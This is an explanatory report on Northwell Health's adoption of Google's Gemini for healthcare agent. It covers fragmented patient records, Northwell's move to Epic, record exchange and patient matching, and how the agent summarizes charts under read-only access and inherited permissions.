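# Northwell Health's use of Google's Gemini for healthcare to connect fragmented patient records

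## What Northwell and Google announced in November 2026

Gemini for healthcare is an AI product for hospitals and health insurers. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to organizations, released it in the United States on 10 November 2026 as a preview, which lets customers use it before its general release. Northwell Health, the largest health system in New York State, is one of seven launch customers.

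Northwell's chief executive, John D'Angelo, used a hypothetical example from the emergency room to argue for connecting patient records. Doctors there often treat people whose medical history exists somewhere but isn't available to them. A doctor may order a CT scan (a detailed X-ray picture of the inside of the body) without knowing that the patient has already had four for the same condition. *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (Gioino, 2026) reported the example from an interview for Fortune magazine.

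D'Angelo trained as an emergency physician and became chief executive in October 2025. Northwell is headquartered in New Hyde Park, on Long Island, and treats people in and around New York City. Google Cloud (2022) reported that it had 21 hospitals, 850 outpatient facilities, 80,000 employees and more than two million patients a year. Lou and Lorenzen (2021), in *At Northwell Health, data interoperability and AI saves time and lives*, had counted 23 hospitals eight months earlier. Both counts are more than four years old, so they give only a rough idea of Northwell's current size.

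A health system keeps each patient's notes, results, medicines and orders in software called an electronic health record. Northwell is moving to software from Epic, the largest US supplier. A hospital across town keeps its own records, perhaps in another company's software, and a Northwell doctor cannot open them directly. Separate organizations send each other patient records through networks and rules known as health information exchange.

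### D'Angelo's argument

D'Angelo told Gioino that fragmentation accounts "in my mind" for some of the growth in medical costs. When a patient's information is spread across several places, he said, the doctor is "either playing detective or I just have to assume", meaning that the doctor either spends time hunting for earlier results or goes ahead as if there were none. In his account, going ahead without them leads to repeat tests, which someone has to pay for. D'Angelo called this overutilization, the industry's word for care beyond what patients need.

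D'Angelo presented this fairly modest claim as an opinion, based on clinical experience, and gave no count of repeat scans at Northwell. The first steps of his argument are hard to dispute, since a doctor without the history has to search or guess. The later steps need more support. A doctor may have good reason to scan again, such as checking whether something has grown, and the old images then make the new scan more useful but don't replace it. The history also has to arrive in time, because a doctor who suspects bleeding in the brain will not wait for it. Avoiding a scan saves money for whoever would have paid for it, which may not be the patient.

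D'Angelo also complained that for every 10 minutes with a patient, a doctor spends 20 at the computer, writing notes and looking for old data. Insurers add to the workload by requiring prior authorization, which is their approval before they will pay for certain treatments or tests. They can also issue a denial, a refusal to approve or pay for care, and Northwell employs about 400 people to contest denials.

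Labor savings would come from spending fewer paid hours on paperwork rather than from avoiding scans, so they require different evidence. A product could halve the time a doctor needs to search a chart without changing the number of CT scans.

### Google's answer

In *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, Thomas Kurian (2026), the chief executive of Google Cloud, described nearly the same problem. He wrote that healthcare "runs on fragmented data", with patient records, coverage policies and clinical evidence in systems that do not work together. He proposed using an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes a goal from its user, plans the steps and uses other software to carry them out. The agent is meant to coordinate work across the systems that a hospital or insurer already runs, with people overseeing it.

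Aashima Gupta, who directs Google Cloud's healthcare strategy, told Gioino that nurses and doctors spend much of the day moving information between systems. She said "humans are acting as an integration layer today", referring to the part of a computer system that passes data from one program to another. Google proposes to have the agent do this work instead.

Google's account of the problem differs from D'Angelo's. According to HelenTech's *Google Cloud、医療向け AI「Gemini for healthcare」を発表。米国でプレビュー版を提供開始* (2026), a Japanese summary of Google's press release, Kurian said that healthcare's difficulty is putting data to use in a heavily regulated industry, not a shortage of information. Gupta (2026) made a similar point in March in *Helping healthcare move from data to agentic action*, writing that the industry went digital and may have ended up with records that are harder to navigate than paper.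 Both describe organizations that cannot make good use of the information they have, whereas D'Angelo's emergency doctor may not have the information at all.

An agent that reads quickly can clearly help with a long, badly organized chart. It can help with a missing chart only if there is a link to the other hospital or if that hospital's records have already reached Northwell. HelenTech reports that Google includes outside records among the material the agent can summarize. How those records reach the agent is a separate question, and D'Angelo's CT example depends on it.

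Kurian also wrote in his post that clinicians spend nearly 28 hours a week manually reconciling information. The figure comes from a 2024 survey by Google Cloud and The Harris Poll, and HelenTech describes it as time spent on medical documentation and administrative procedures, a much wider category. The 28 hours are therefore not an estimate of the time connected records could save, because they include work such as writing up a morning's visit, which a doctor would have to do even if every old record were in one place.

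Google is selling Gemini for healthcare both to hospitals that ask for insurance approvals and to the insurers that grant or refuse them. *Google’s Gemini for healthcare puts focus ‘back on human health’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the customers besides Northwell: HCA Healthcare and Hartford HealthCare, which run hospitals; Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, an insurer; Highmark Health, which owns an insurer and hospitals; Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group; and Stanford School of Medicine.

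### What Google says the product can do

Gioino lists the agent's main functions. It can combine a patient's records from Epic and other systems into one summary and point out conflicts or gaps. It can prepare and review prior authorizations, check insurance coverage and estimate what the patient will owe. It can also search medical guidelines, including those of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO).

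Google packages much of this as skills, each a set of written instructions the agent follows to do one healthcare task. The product comes with five. As HelenTech describes them, one skill organizes a patient's history, separating current problems from resolved ones and listing allergies and discrepancies between medicine lists. Another prepares staff for an appointment by checking recent events, current medicines, unfinished tests and consent forms. A skill for prior authorization assembles the evidence from the chart and drafts an appeal if the insurer refuses. Insurers' staff can use the other two to compare a request with medical policy or to answer members' questions about benefits.

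The agent reads data through connectors, which link it to other systems such as Epic or a claims system. Jasmine Pennic (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer* that the connectors do not require a hospital to move its data and that they keep staff's existing access permissions. The agent can read records from Epic and its rival Oracle Health but cannot write to them, as Constantin notes, so a doctor or nurse still makes every change.

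In D'Angelo's example, then, the agent could show a doctor the earlier scan result, but the doctor would decide whether to repeat the scan. None of the five skills is designed specifically to catch repeat scans. The agent might catch one while summarizing a record or preparing for an appointment, but people do not make appointments for the emergency room. Hospitals can write their own skills, so Northwell could add one for this purpose, but whether it intends to is unknown.

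The product is still at an early stage, with a preview open to customers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces, according to Daws (2026) in *Google Cloud launches Gemini for Healthcare in preview*. Hughes (2026), in *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*, writes that Google is betting that links between systems will reduce burnout among clinicians and help separate systems work together. Kurian made a larger claim in the press release on the first day of the preview, saying that Google had built a platform that "resolves chronic bottlenecks".

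Other companies are already adding to Gemini for Healthcare. *Waystar to Bring Revenue Cycle Intelligence to Google Cloud's Gemini for Healthcare* (Fred Pennic, 25 November 2026) reported that Waystar, which sells billing and claims software, would supply connectors and claims tools. Among other things, these let staff check in ordinary language whether a patient has coverage. Customers such as Northwell could therefore do more with the product, but the report doesn't show that Northwell will use these tools.

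### What Northwell has said it will do

Northwell has said far less than Google. It is a launch customer, and its chief executive has named the problems that concern him: missing histories, repeat scans, the hours doctors spend at the computer and the work of fighting denials. His remarks do not commit Northwell to using the product in any particular department or for any particular task. According to Fortune's headline, hospitals like Northwell hope for lower medical bills, but this does not commit them to a target.

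No detailed plan for Northwell's use of Gemini for healthcare is publicly known, and little can be inferred from the label "launch customer." Kurian said that Google built the product while working directly with its healthcare customers, so Northwell may have tried parts of it before November. It may instead have signed a contract and not yet begun using the product.

As far as is publicly known, neither company has said which Northwell hospitals or clinics will use the product, when they will start, how many people will have access or who they will be. Emergency doctors would be the natural users if the aim is to avoid repeat scans, and the staff who contest denials if the aim is to save labor. Constantin reports that Google charges by the seat or by use, but the amount Northwell pays, which would offset any savings, is not public. No savings target or results from Northwell have appeared,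 though results would be unlikely less than a month after the launch.

A bigger problem is that Northwell has not published, in connection with the launch, how many repeat scans it performed before introducing the agent. It would need that number to show later that repeat scans fell. The start date also matters because Northwell is changing its record software in the same period, and a common record could reduce repeat scans by itself. If both changes reach a hospital at about the same time, a simple before-and-after comparison will not show which one caused any drop.

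### The earlier agreements with Google Cloud

Northwell and Google Cloud have worked together since 2018, and the public results come from the first few years. In November 2021, Lou, a product manager at Google, and Lorenzen, a software director at Northwell, described two projects.

The first was a phone app for rounds, the visits that doctors and nurses make from bed to bed. It gathers data from several sources and selects what is relevant to the user, since a nurse and a cardiologist look for different things. Before the app, staff took an average of seven to nine minutes to find the data they needed to make decisions about one patient. With it, the data reached their phones in less than a second. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the first figure is the time people spent searching and the second is only the time a computer takes to deliver the data, which staff still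 have to read. Lou and Lorenzen, who both had a stake in the project, did not explain how the minutes were measured or how many staff took part. Even so, the app shows that Northwell had brought scattered data together for its clinicians years before the new product existed.

In the other project, Northwell built an AI model that searches radiology reports for lung nodules, small spots that can turn out to be cancer, that were found by chance. For example, a patient might have a chest CT after a car accident, and the report mentions a nodule that nobody follows up because the patient came in about something else. The model finds such reports so that doctors can contact the patients. Lorenzen said that his team built the system in a week. The project complicates D'Angelo's argument a little, because making better use of existing records could help a health system avoid some scans but also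 give doctors good reason to order others.

A broader agreement followed on 13 July 2022, when Michael Dowling was chief executive. Northwell made Google Cloud its preferred cloud platform. Google Cloud said patients would get better digital scheduling, and software would automate dealings with insurers and summarize medical information. Predictions would help Northwell plan its capacity and identify at-risk patients early enough to act. Nurses and doctors would also get recommendations that connected facts from different records rather than only summarizing them.

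Sophy Lu, then Northwell's chief information officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that work would begin as soon as September and that she hoped to see many of the initial migrations to Google's cloud within the next couple of years (around 2024). She also wanted conversational AI to route some of the calls coming into Northwell's call center.

Two of the aims from 2022, summaries and automated dealings with insurers, are now selling points of Gemini for healthcare. Four years on, D'Angelo still describes doctors hunting for old data and a department of hundreds arguing with insurers. This is not enough evidence to conclude that the 2022 agreement failed. Northwell may have completed the move to Google's cloud, which Lu called the foundation for the rest, and the AI of 2022 was far worse than today's at summarizing long records. No published results from the agreement have come to light,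 so it is unclear which of its promises Northwell has already kept and which it is now attempting again.

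## Bringing a patient's scattered records within reach

An AI agent can summarize only the records it can reach. Parts of a Northwell patient's history may be in separate systems within Northwell, and other parts may be held by rival hospitals, independent doctors or imaging centers. Northwell can consolidate its own records by buying one system and moving everyone onto it, which is slow and expensive but within its control. It receives an outside record only if another organization recognizes the patient and sends it.

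### Northwell's move to Epic

In March 2023, Northwell chose Epic and promised a single patient record across its clinics, emergency rooms, hospital wards and aftercare, with the first sites to switch in 2025. Joseph Moscola, an executive vice president, said in Northwell Health's *Northwell selects Epic to deliver next-generation electronic health record* that Northwell would also use Google Cloud to "discover data insights". The plan from the start was therefore for Epic to hold the record and Google to help analyze it.

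At the time, Northwell used software from Allscripts, as Susan Morse reported in *Northwell selects Epic to integrate its electronic health record*. Fred Pennic (2023) reported in *Northwell to Deploy Epic Enterprise EHR Platform Across System* that Northwell had extended its contract for the Allscripts platform, Sunrise, through 2027. The extension allowed Northwell to run the old and new software side by side for years.

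Allscripts was only part of what Northwell had to replace. In spring 2025 Nancy Beran, its chief quality officer for outpatient care, said about 5,000 physicians and at least 1,500 other clinicians were spread across more than 30 record systems. *Inside Northwell’s $1.2B plan to unify 30+ EHRs with Epic*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Northwell's hospitals already shared one medical record and that the fragmentation was in the outpatient sites. This matters for D'Angelo's argument because even before Epic, a doctor in one Northwell emergency room could probably find a CT report from another Northwell hospital, but a note from a Northwell specialist's office would have been harder to find. Hospitals account for only about 46% of Northwell's business, so the fragmented part is the larger one.

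Northwell's 11 outpatient pharmacies each had their own systems, and a pharmacist at one could not always see a prescription filled at another. After the pharmacies moved to Epic, pharmacists could open the same patient records as physicians for the first time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic is reshaping Northwell’s pharmacy operations*.

The project costs $1.2 billion, about 7% of Northwell's 2023 revenue. It topped Becker's Hospital Review's *10 most expensive EHR projects of ’25*, followed by an $800 million project at Trinity Health in Michigan. Some of the money goes toward replacing Northwell's billing systems. Michele Cusack, the chief financial officer, called the records and billing systems together "essentially the central nervous system" of the organization.

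Epic now encourages customers to switch every site on the same day. Its founder, Judy Faulkner, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Rip the Band-Aid off’* that the company used to favor slow installations but found that they created too much temporary work. Utah-based Intermountain Health switched 33 hospitals at once. Northwell chose to switch region by region. Kristin Myers, its chief digital officer, acknowledged that a single date can reduce fragmentation and avoid long periods of overlapping systems, but said that Northwell needed a more controlled transition because of its size and variety.

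That is a defensible choice, since a failed switch could disrupt care across the whole region. But until the last region moves, some Northwell hospitals use Epic and others use older software, so the project has temporarily divided the one part of Northwell that already had a common record. How well the old and new systems connect in the meantime is not public.

### Which hospitals have switched

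Northwell completed its first major switch to Epic in late 2025, Myers told Becker's Hospital Review for *9 epic updates in 30 days*. It planned to move its Central Region, on Long Island, on 30 May 2026. D'Angelo ran that region before becoming chief executive, and Northwell said at the time that it had six hospitals and more than 270 outpatient sites. Cusack had expected the second wave to bring 40,000 users onto Epic at once, one of the largest such switches in the company's history.

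Shortly before the switch, Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends* gave another date, 7 November 2026, for four hospitals and 538 outpatient sites to move to the new system. Northwell had finished transferring future appointments to it on 16 October, which suggests that the plan was well advanced.

No list of the Northwell hospitals now using Epic has been found, and neither the May nor the November switch has been publicly confirmed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals going live on Epic in 2026, by state* lists only Kaleida Health in Buffalo for New York. Kaleida switched on 30 May, the day Northwell had planned to switch its Central Region. Northwell's omission proves little, because the list also leaves out the November date. It remains unclear whether the November date was for a third wave or a delayed part of the second.

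If every wave went ahead as planned, ten hospitals have joined those that switched in 2025. Northwell Health has 28 hospitals and more than 1,050 outpatient facilities. The migration should finish by 2027, according to Southwick (2026) in *Northwell Health’s chief digital officer on AI and helping clinicians*, so some hospitals are very probably still using older software.

Seven of the 28 hospitals came from Nuvance Health, a system based in Danbury, Connecticut, whose merger with Northwell was due to close on 1 May 2025. Shortly before that date, Becker's Hospital Review wrote that Epic could be supporting the combined organization within two to three years. It is unclear which record systems the Nuvance hospitals use today or when they will switch. The $1.2 billion cost and the count of 30 record systems both predate the merger, so they may not include Nuvance.

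After a hospital switches, its new system may still lack part of its patients' history. When two San Francisco hospitals moved from the record supplier Cerner to Epic in October 2025, their owner, UCSF Health, gave staff a guide to where older information would be, *Data Access for APeX* (2025). Vital signs and allergies going back to 2000 were in Epic. Radiology images were tentatively scheduled for later in October, and scanned documents, including some heart test results, were to follow in mid-November. The guide told staff to look in the older systems until then. If Northwell works in a similar order, a doctor in the first weeks after a switch might see a patient's allergies in Epic but have to look elsewhere for an old CT scan.

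Northwell has also signed a deal to buy CityMD's urgent care clinics in New York, including 34 on Long Island, where it already has 38 through a partnership with GoHealth. Hooke (2026) reported in *Northwell Health to acquire CityMD urgent care network* that regulators still have to review the purchase and that the two businesses will operate separately until it closes. Neither company has said what will happen to CityMD's records, which matter because an urgent care clinic is a likely place for a patient to go shortly before an emergency room visit.

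### How a hospital asks for an outside record

Even on Long Island, most care takes place outside Northwell. Fitch, a credit rating agency, put Northwell's share of the Long Island market at 39% in 2025 and rival Catholic Health's at 18%, according to Traders Union's *Catholic Health Services of Long Island rating affirmed at A-*. Finishing the Epic project would not by itself bring in records from other providers.

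To get one of those records, Northwell's software must first identify the patient. A clerk in the emergency room takes the patient's name, date of birth, sex, address and phone number. The software has to rely on these details because the United States has no national patient number, and Congress has for decades barred the federal health department from spending money to adopt one.

Next, the software has to identify who might hold a record. It can query nearby hospitals, hospitals the patient has mentioned, or a regional exchange, which keeps an index of patients and the organizations that have treated them. Hospitals can set the software to send these queries automatically when a patient arrives, which matters in an emergency room, where staff may not have time to start a search.

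The hospital that holds the record then checks whether it may share it. Federal privacy law generally lets hospitals exchange records for treatment without asking the patient each time. Stricter rules protect many addiction treatment records. New York has also required a patient's written consent before a doctor can look through the state's own network, except in emergencies when the patient cannot give it. A patient who is awake and in pain may therefore have to sign a consent form before the doctor can see records already in the network.

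If the check succeeds, the holder's computer sends documents, usually a standard summary of the patient's illnesses, medicines, allergies and recent results. It may also send notes and test reports, but normally sends only part of the chart.

Finally, Northwell's software files the records it receives. A clinician can often accept a medicine or allergy into the patient's main record with a few clicks, but a long note or scan report usually stays in a separate area for outside records until somebody opens it.

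### The networks that carry the requests

Epic runs its own exchange, Care Everywhere, which connects hospitals that use its software. Each Northwell hospital that switches to Epic can therefore easily exchange records with other Epic customers, a benefit separate from connecting Northwell's own scattered records.

Hospitals that use different software need a way to exchange records. The federal government set up the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) for this purpose, and it began operating in December 2023. Under its common rules, existing networks pass along each other's requests, so a hospital needs to join only one of them. The hospital's record supplier often provides the connection. *17 Epic updates in 30 days*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, notes for example that Bryan Health in Nebraska used its Epic system to take part. Joining is voluntary, and hospitals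 cannot use TEFCA to find records at a practice that has not joined.

New York's own network, the Statewide Health Information Network for New York, links several regional exchanges, including Healthix, which serves New York City and Long Island. State rules require hospitals and many other licensed facilities to connect if they use certified record software. The requirement does not extend to private doctors' offices, and many imaging centers are legally private radiology practices.

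Healthix has said for some years that it has records on more than 20 million people, although only about 11 million live in the city and on Long Island. Visitors, commuters and people who have moved away or died must explain much of the difference. Some of it may come from duplicate records for the same patient.

Not every hospital in the state is moving to Epic either. Samaritan Health in Watertown, near the Canadian border, chose software from Epic's competitor Meditech in November 2026 and will use Meditech's exchange service, according to Jasmine Pennic (2026) in *Samaritan Health to Deploy MEDITECH Expanse to Consolidate Disparate EHRs*. A Northwell doctor will rarely need a record from Watertown, but the same gap can exist between neighboring hospitals that use different suppliers.

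### When the match goes wrong

All of these networks depend on patient matching, which means deciding whether records held in different places belong to the same person. Software compares the details each organization has on file and scores how well they agree. It treats the records as a match if the score is above a certain threshold.

Suppose a woman has married and moved since an earlier scan. Her surname, address and phone number differ from those the other hospital has on file, so the software may fail to match her to her earlier records and return nothing. The doctor then sees the same empty list that a patient with no history would have, and has no reason to suspect that a scan exists.

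Such misses can be common. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2018 that organizations exchanging records may fail to link them as often as half the time. Even within one facility, up to one patient in five may not be matched to all of their records. Both figures are old and come from the high end of a wide range of failure rates. No match rate for Northwell is public. A hospital with careful registration clerks that exchanges records with another Epic customer may do much better.

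Software can also make the opposite mistake and join the records of two strangers. The hospital district in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, once found 2,488 patients named Maria Garcia in its files, 231 of whom shared a date of birth with another Maria Garcia. Chance would produce roughly that many, since among 2,488 people born over about 70 years, or some 25,000 days, around 240 would be expected to share a date of birth with someone else in the group. Many names are common in a large city, so a name and a birth date together are not enough to identify a patient.

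Wrongly merging two patients' records can do more harm than missing a match. A doctor might read that a patient had a clear head scan last week when the scan was another patient's. Hospitals therefore tend to require a high match score before merging records, which reduces wrong mergers but increases missed matches. The rate of wrong mergers is less well known than the rate of missed matches, partly because a merged record looks complete and staff have little reason to check it.

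Software that is better at reading records does not reliably protect against mistakenly combining two patients' records. An agent that receives both under a single name may detect a contradiction, such as two blood types, but the records of two middle-aged women with back pain might not contradict each other.

### Why reports travel further than images

After a CT scan, a radiologist studies the images and writes a report, usually about a page long. The report goes into the patient's record, and hospitals can include it in the standard documents they send each other. The images go into a separate archive. One CT scan can consist of hundreds of images and take up thousands of times as much space as its report, and the usual record exchange was not designed to move images.

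Two hospitals that want to share images generally need an additional arrangement. One may send a link that opens the other's viewer, or both may subscribe to a service that copies images between archives. Both sides have to set this up and maintain it. Without such an arrangement, the patient brings a disc, or a clerk phones the other hospital's radiology department and waits.

The report is enough for some decisions, such as when a doctor wants to know whether a patient had kidney stones in March. But a surgeon planning an operation will usually want to see the images, as will a radiologist judging whether a spot has grown by two millimeters. The earlier report may not mention the spot at all if it seemed unimportant at the time. Connecting records in the ordinary sense therefore removes only some of the need for a new scan, which matters when interpreting studies of how record exchange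 affects repeat imaging.

### One patient, three earlier scans

D'Angelo's hypothetical patient had four earlier CT scans. In a simpler hypothetical case, a man with recurring abdominal pain comes to the emergency room of a Northwell hospital that already uses Epic. He has had one scan at a Northwell hospital that still uses the older software, one at NYU Langone and one at an independent imaging center in Queens.

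The scan at the other Northwell hospital should be the easiest to find, but how staff get to it depends on what Northwell has built for the transition to Epic. Staff may have a link from Epic to the old system, or they may have to log in to it separately. If they have neither option, they may still be able to get the report through Healthix, even though Northwell owns the record. The images could be easier to reach than the report if the two hospitals share an image archive. Most of this difficulty should disappear once the second hospital and its older data have moved to Epic.

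NYU Langone is a competitor, but the route to its record is probably the most direct. A Northwell doctor may be able to read a scan report from NYU Langone more easily than one from a Northwell hospital a few miles away. NYU Langone runs Epic across its system, as described in its *Epic Provides Seamless, Digital Integration & Enhances Communication Between Patients & Providers*. Care Everywhere can request the record as soon as the patient registers, and the report should arrive as text if his details match. The images will come only if the two organizations have also set up image sharing.

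The report from the imaging center in Queens is the hardest record to get. The center normally sends it to the doctor who ordered the scan. If that doctor uses Epic or belongs to a connected network, the emergency doctor may be able to get a copy there. If the center has chosen to send its reports to Healthix, the emergency doctor can see them with the patient's consent. Otherwise, the best option may be to ask the patient, who might be able to open the report on his phone. An agent at Northwell would have no information about this scan unless the patient mentioned it or it appeared in a note in another record.

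In all three cases, Google's connectors are used after records have been exchanged, and they do not require an imaging center in Queens to join a network.

### Does Epic already do the connecting?

A skeptic could object that Northwell is paying Google to solve a problem that Epic is about to solve anyway. Epic's share of US acute care hospitals was 32.9% in 2021, according to figures Morse took from the research firm KLAS, and had reached 43.7% by 2025. Its share is even higher around New York City, where NewYork-Presbyterian, Mount Sinai, Montefiore and the city's public hospitals all use Epic. More than 60% of New Yorkers have an Epic record, according to a hospital's undated news release reported by CNYBJ, a business journal in central New York. Once Northwell finishes its own move to Epic, patients who go from one of the area's large hospital systems to another will usually remain within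 Epic.

This argument is largely right about reach. The Epic project should do far more than Gemini to let doctors at one Northwell site see records from another, and Care Everywhere will cover many of the remaining records. The 60% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a person with a record in Epic may also have records elsewhere. The independent imaging centers remain a gap, which Google's product does not fill either.

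Google has a better case once the records have arrived. In federal survey results for 2023, 71% of US hospitals reported that they routinely had the outside information they needed when treating a patient, but only 42% reported that their clinicians routinely used it. These percentages are rough because hospitals were describing their own practice, but the difference is too large to ignore. A patient with a long illness may have dozens of outside documents, many of which repeat the same list of medicines. The one line that matters, perhaps about a CT scan in March, may be near the end of the ninth document, and an emergency doctor with several people waiting may reasonably decide not to look for it.

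D'Angelo's phrase "playing detective" fits records that arrive but go unread at least as well as it fits missing ones. If unread records are Northwell's main problem, an agent that reads them all in seconds could help a good deal, and connecting more hospitals would only add to the records that staff have to read. If the main problem is that records never arrive, spending money on connections and better matching would help more.

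Northwell could find out which is the case by taking a few hundred repeat CT scans from its emergency rooms and checking whether each earlier report had reached its systems before the doctor ordered the new scan. Record software logs who opens each document, so Northwell could also see whether anyone had opened the report.

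## How Gemini summarizes the records and how patient data is protected

Suppose the man with recurring abdominal pain goes home from the emergency room and has an appointment with a Northwell stomach specialist the following week. The day before the appointment, a nurse asks Google's agent to "prepare this patient's chart before the visit." Google has not published a complete example of such a request, but its product descriptions are detailed enough to outline how the agent would handle one.

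### From the request to the summary

The agent first picks a skill that fits the request, in this case the one for preparing an appointment. Experts wrote the skills to follow standard operating procedures, according to Pennic. Without such a skill, an AI model could write a fluent history of the man's stomach trouble but leave out the blood test that nobody has done yet.

Next, the agent plans its steps. Google made the healthcare product by adding skills and connectors to a general workplace agent, which Kurian (2026) introduced in October in *Gemini at Work 2026*. Sood (2026) reports in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that the general agent can work through long tasks without constant input and hand parts of them to specialized sub-agents. For this patient, it might fetch the list of diagnoses, then the medicines, then the past year's notes and results, and finally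 the documents from other hospitals. The agent can change its plan as it works. If a family doctor's note mentions a CT scan in Queens, for example, it can go back and search for the report.

The agent reads data through its connectors. Constantin lists medical records, billing platforms, clinical guidelines and US Medicare datasets as sources. Billing data can be useful in a medical summary because a charge for a scan suggests that the scan took place, even when the report is missing.

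Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* describes two ways connectors can work, federation and ingestion. In federation, the agent queries the original system each time somebody asks a question. In ingestion, the connector copies data into Google's platform and indexes it for searching. A live query can pick up a blood result from this morning. A copy is faster to search, but it may be out of date and gives the hospital a second store of patient data to protect. Google says hospitals need not move their data, which suggests that the agent queries Epic directly, though there could still be an indexed copy alongside the original. The method Northwell would use is not public.

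The agent then compares the records it has found. Epic might list a daily dose of 20 milligrams for the man's stomach medicine while a letter from NYU Langone lists 40. The agent should report both doses with their dates, without choosing between them. The later document can be wrong, since somebody may have copied an old list into it, and the man may have stopped taking the medicine, so the nurse will have to ask him.

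Gaps are harder to spot than conflicts because the agent needs some sign that a document is missing, such as the family doctor's mention of a scan in Queens that has no matching report.

Finally, the agent writes the summary and cites a source for each finding so that the nurse can open the original. The more precise the citation, the less time the nurse spends checking it. A nurse can check a link to one sentence in a radiology report in seconds, but has to search again if the link opens a 40-page scanned file. The nurse also can't tell from the citations what the agent left out, which is one reason to study the error rates of AI summaries separately.

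### The ready-made skills

The appointment skill is one of five that Google supplies. The table follows HelenTech's account of them.

| Skill | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Organizing a patient's history | The hospital's record and outside records | Current and resolved problems, allergies, and discrepancies between medicine lists |
| Preparing for an appointment or procedure | The patient's record | Recent events, current medicines, unfinished tests and consent forms |
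| Prior authorization and appeals | Evidence from the chart and the insurer's policy | A file supporting the request, a warning about missing paperwork and, after a refusal, a draft appeal |
| Reviewing requests, for insurers | The hospital's request and the insurer's medical policy | An organized case for a human reviewer, with findings traced to the documents |
| Checking benefits, for insurers | The booklet describing a plan's benefits | An estimate of what the member will pay, whether a provider is in the plan's network, and the steps behind the answer |

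Only the first two skills prepare a doctor to see a patient, and they overlap. HelenTech mentions outside records for the history skill but not for the appointment skill. The nurse may therefore need to ask for both, or the agent may combine them automatically. The difference matters for this patient because two of his three earlier scans were done outside Northwell.

Customers can also add agents from other companies. Pennic gives the example of an assistant for cancer guidelines from the American Society of Clinical Oncology. If one of the man's scans had shown a tumor, the specialist could ask the assistant what the society recommends next. The answer would apply to patients with that kind of tumor in general, so the specialist would still have to judge whether it suited this patient.

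### What read-only access prevents

At launch, the agent has read-only links to Epic and Oracle Health. Constantin reports that support for NextGen Healthcare, which sells record software mainly to doctors' offices, will follow in the coming months.

The record systems that Constantin names do not include Sunrise, Northwell's older hospital software. Northwell could build its own link to Sunrise or copy the records to a system that the agent can already read. If it does neither, the agent will be most useful in the hospitals that have switched to Epic, and will reach the other hospitals and outpatient offices only as they switch.

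The agent has read-only access, which keeps some mistakes out of the chart. It cannot delete an allergy, change a dose or order a scan, so a bad summary does no harm if the nurse notices the error and ignores it. The error also doesn't spread automatically to other hospitals through record exchange, as a wrong chart entry could.

Read-only access does not keep the summary's mistakes out of the chart, because people copy text. A busy doctor may paste a paragraph containing a mistake into the visit note and sign it, which puts the mistake in the chart under the doctor's name. When the agent prepares for the next visit, it may cite that note as the source, and the mistake will look better supported than it did the first time. Northwell could reduce the risk by marking pasted AI text in notes, so that later readers, including the agent, can distinguish it from a doctor's own observations.

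The restriction on records also does not necessarily apply to the agent's other tools. Sood reports that the general agent works across Google's office software, Slack and Microsoft 365. An agent that cannot alter a chart might still be able to put patient details into an email or a shared document. That will depend on which of these tools Northwell connects and what it lets the agent do with them.

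The restriction also means that if the agent finds an out-of-date medicine on Epic's list, a nurse has to open Epic and correct the list by hand. This will use up some of the time that the agent saves in reading. Gioino wrote that the agent cannot change records "for now", so Google may relax the limit later. That would save more labor but remove a useful safeguard, and a hospital should want good evidence about errors before accepting the change.

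### Which AI model does the reading

Customers can choose among AI models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin says the product sends simple administrative tasks to fast, cheap models and complex clinical work to models that reason for longer before answering. This is sensible because a hospital makes many small requests, such as checking whether a consent form has a signature, that don't require the best model available. Harder tasks, such as reconciling three medicine lists for a patient with failing kidneys, might require it.

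A task can be harder than it looks. A cheap model can list the medicines of a healthy 30-year-old, but for the man with abdominal pain, the same request involves conflicting doses and a medicine he may have stopped taking. A good routing system would have to check the chart before choosing a model, or start again with a stronger model when the first one finds a conflict. Google has described the routing only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the product does either.

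The choice of models also complicates testing. If Northwell checks 500 summaries from one model and finds them reliable, it has learned little about another model, and the result may not hold for the next version of the same one. Hospitals are used to software that changes only when somebody installs an update. With this product, they would need to know which model generated each summary and test again when the model changes.

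Pennic presents the product's openness to other companies' agents as protection against dependence on a single supplier, but this protection is partial. A hospital can switch to another company's model, but the skills its staff have written and the connectors they rely on still run on Google's platform and may be harder to replace.

### Who can see the patient's data

The agent inherits the permissions of the person using it. If a nurse cannot open a patient's psychiatric notes in Epic, the agent should not be able to open them for her. Northwell can test this independently of Google by having staff with different roles request the same chart.

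Inherited permissions are only as strict as the hospital's existing ones, which tend to be broad. Emergency staff may need the chart of any patient who arrives, so hospitals often let them open most records and check for misuse afterwards. An agent makes this broad access easier to misuse, because an employee curious about a neighbor might get the interesting parts of a long chart in a minute instead of having to read through it.

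Hospitals detect such snooping with audit logs, which list who opened which record and when. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, requires organizations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. If the agent opens 200 documents to answer one question from the nurse, a log that attributes all 200 to her would be misleading, since she may have read only three. Such a log would also make it harder for Northwell to learn whether doctors had looked at an earlier CT report before ordering a new scan. Northwell would have to record the agent's reading separately from its staff's.

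It is also unclear how long the agent keeps what it has read. Pennic says it retains "organizational context," which could mean harmless facts such as a clinic's preferred summary format. Northwell would also need to test that the agent does not carry details from one patient's chart into another's summary.

### What the contract requires and what Google promises

HIPAA lets a hospital give patient data to a supplier without asking each patient if the supplier signs a business associate agreement. The supplier may use the data only as the agreement and the law allow. It must protect the data, report breaches to the hospital, and hold any subcontractor that handles the data to the same restrictions. Federal regulators can penalize the supplier, in this case Google, directly if it fails to meet these duties. Outsiders cannot read Northwell's agreement to see exactly which uses it permits.

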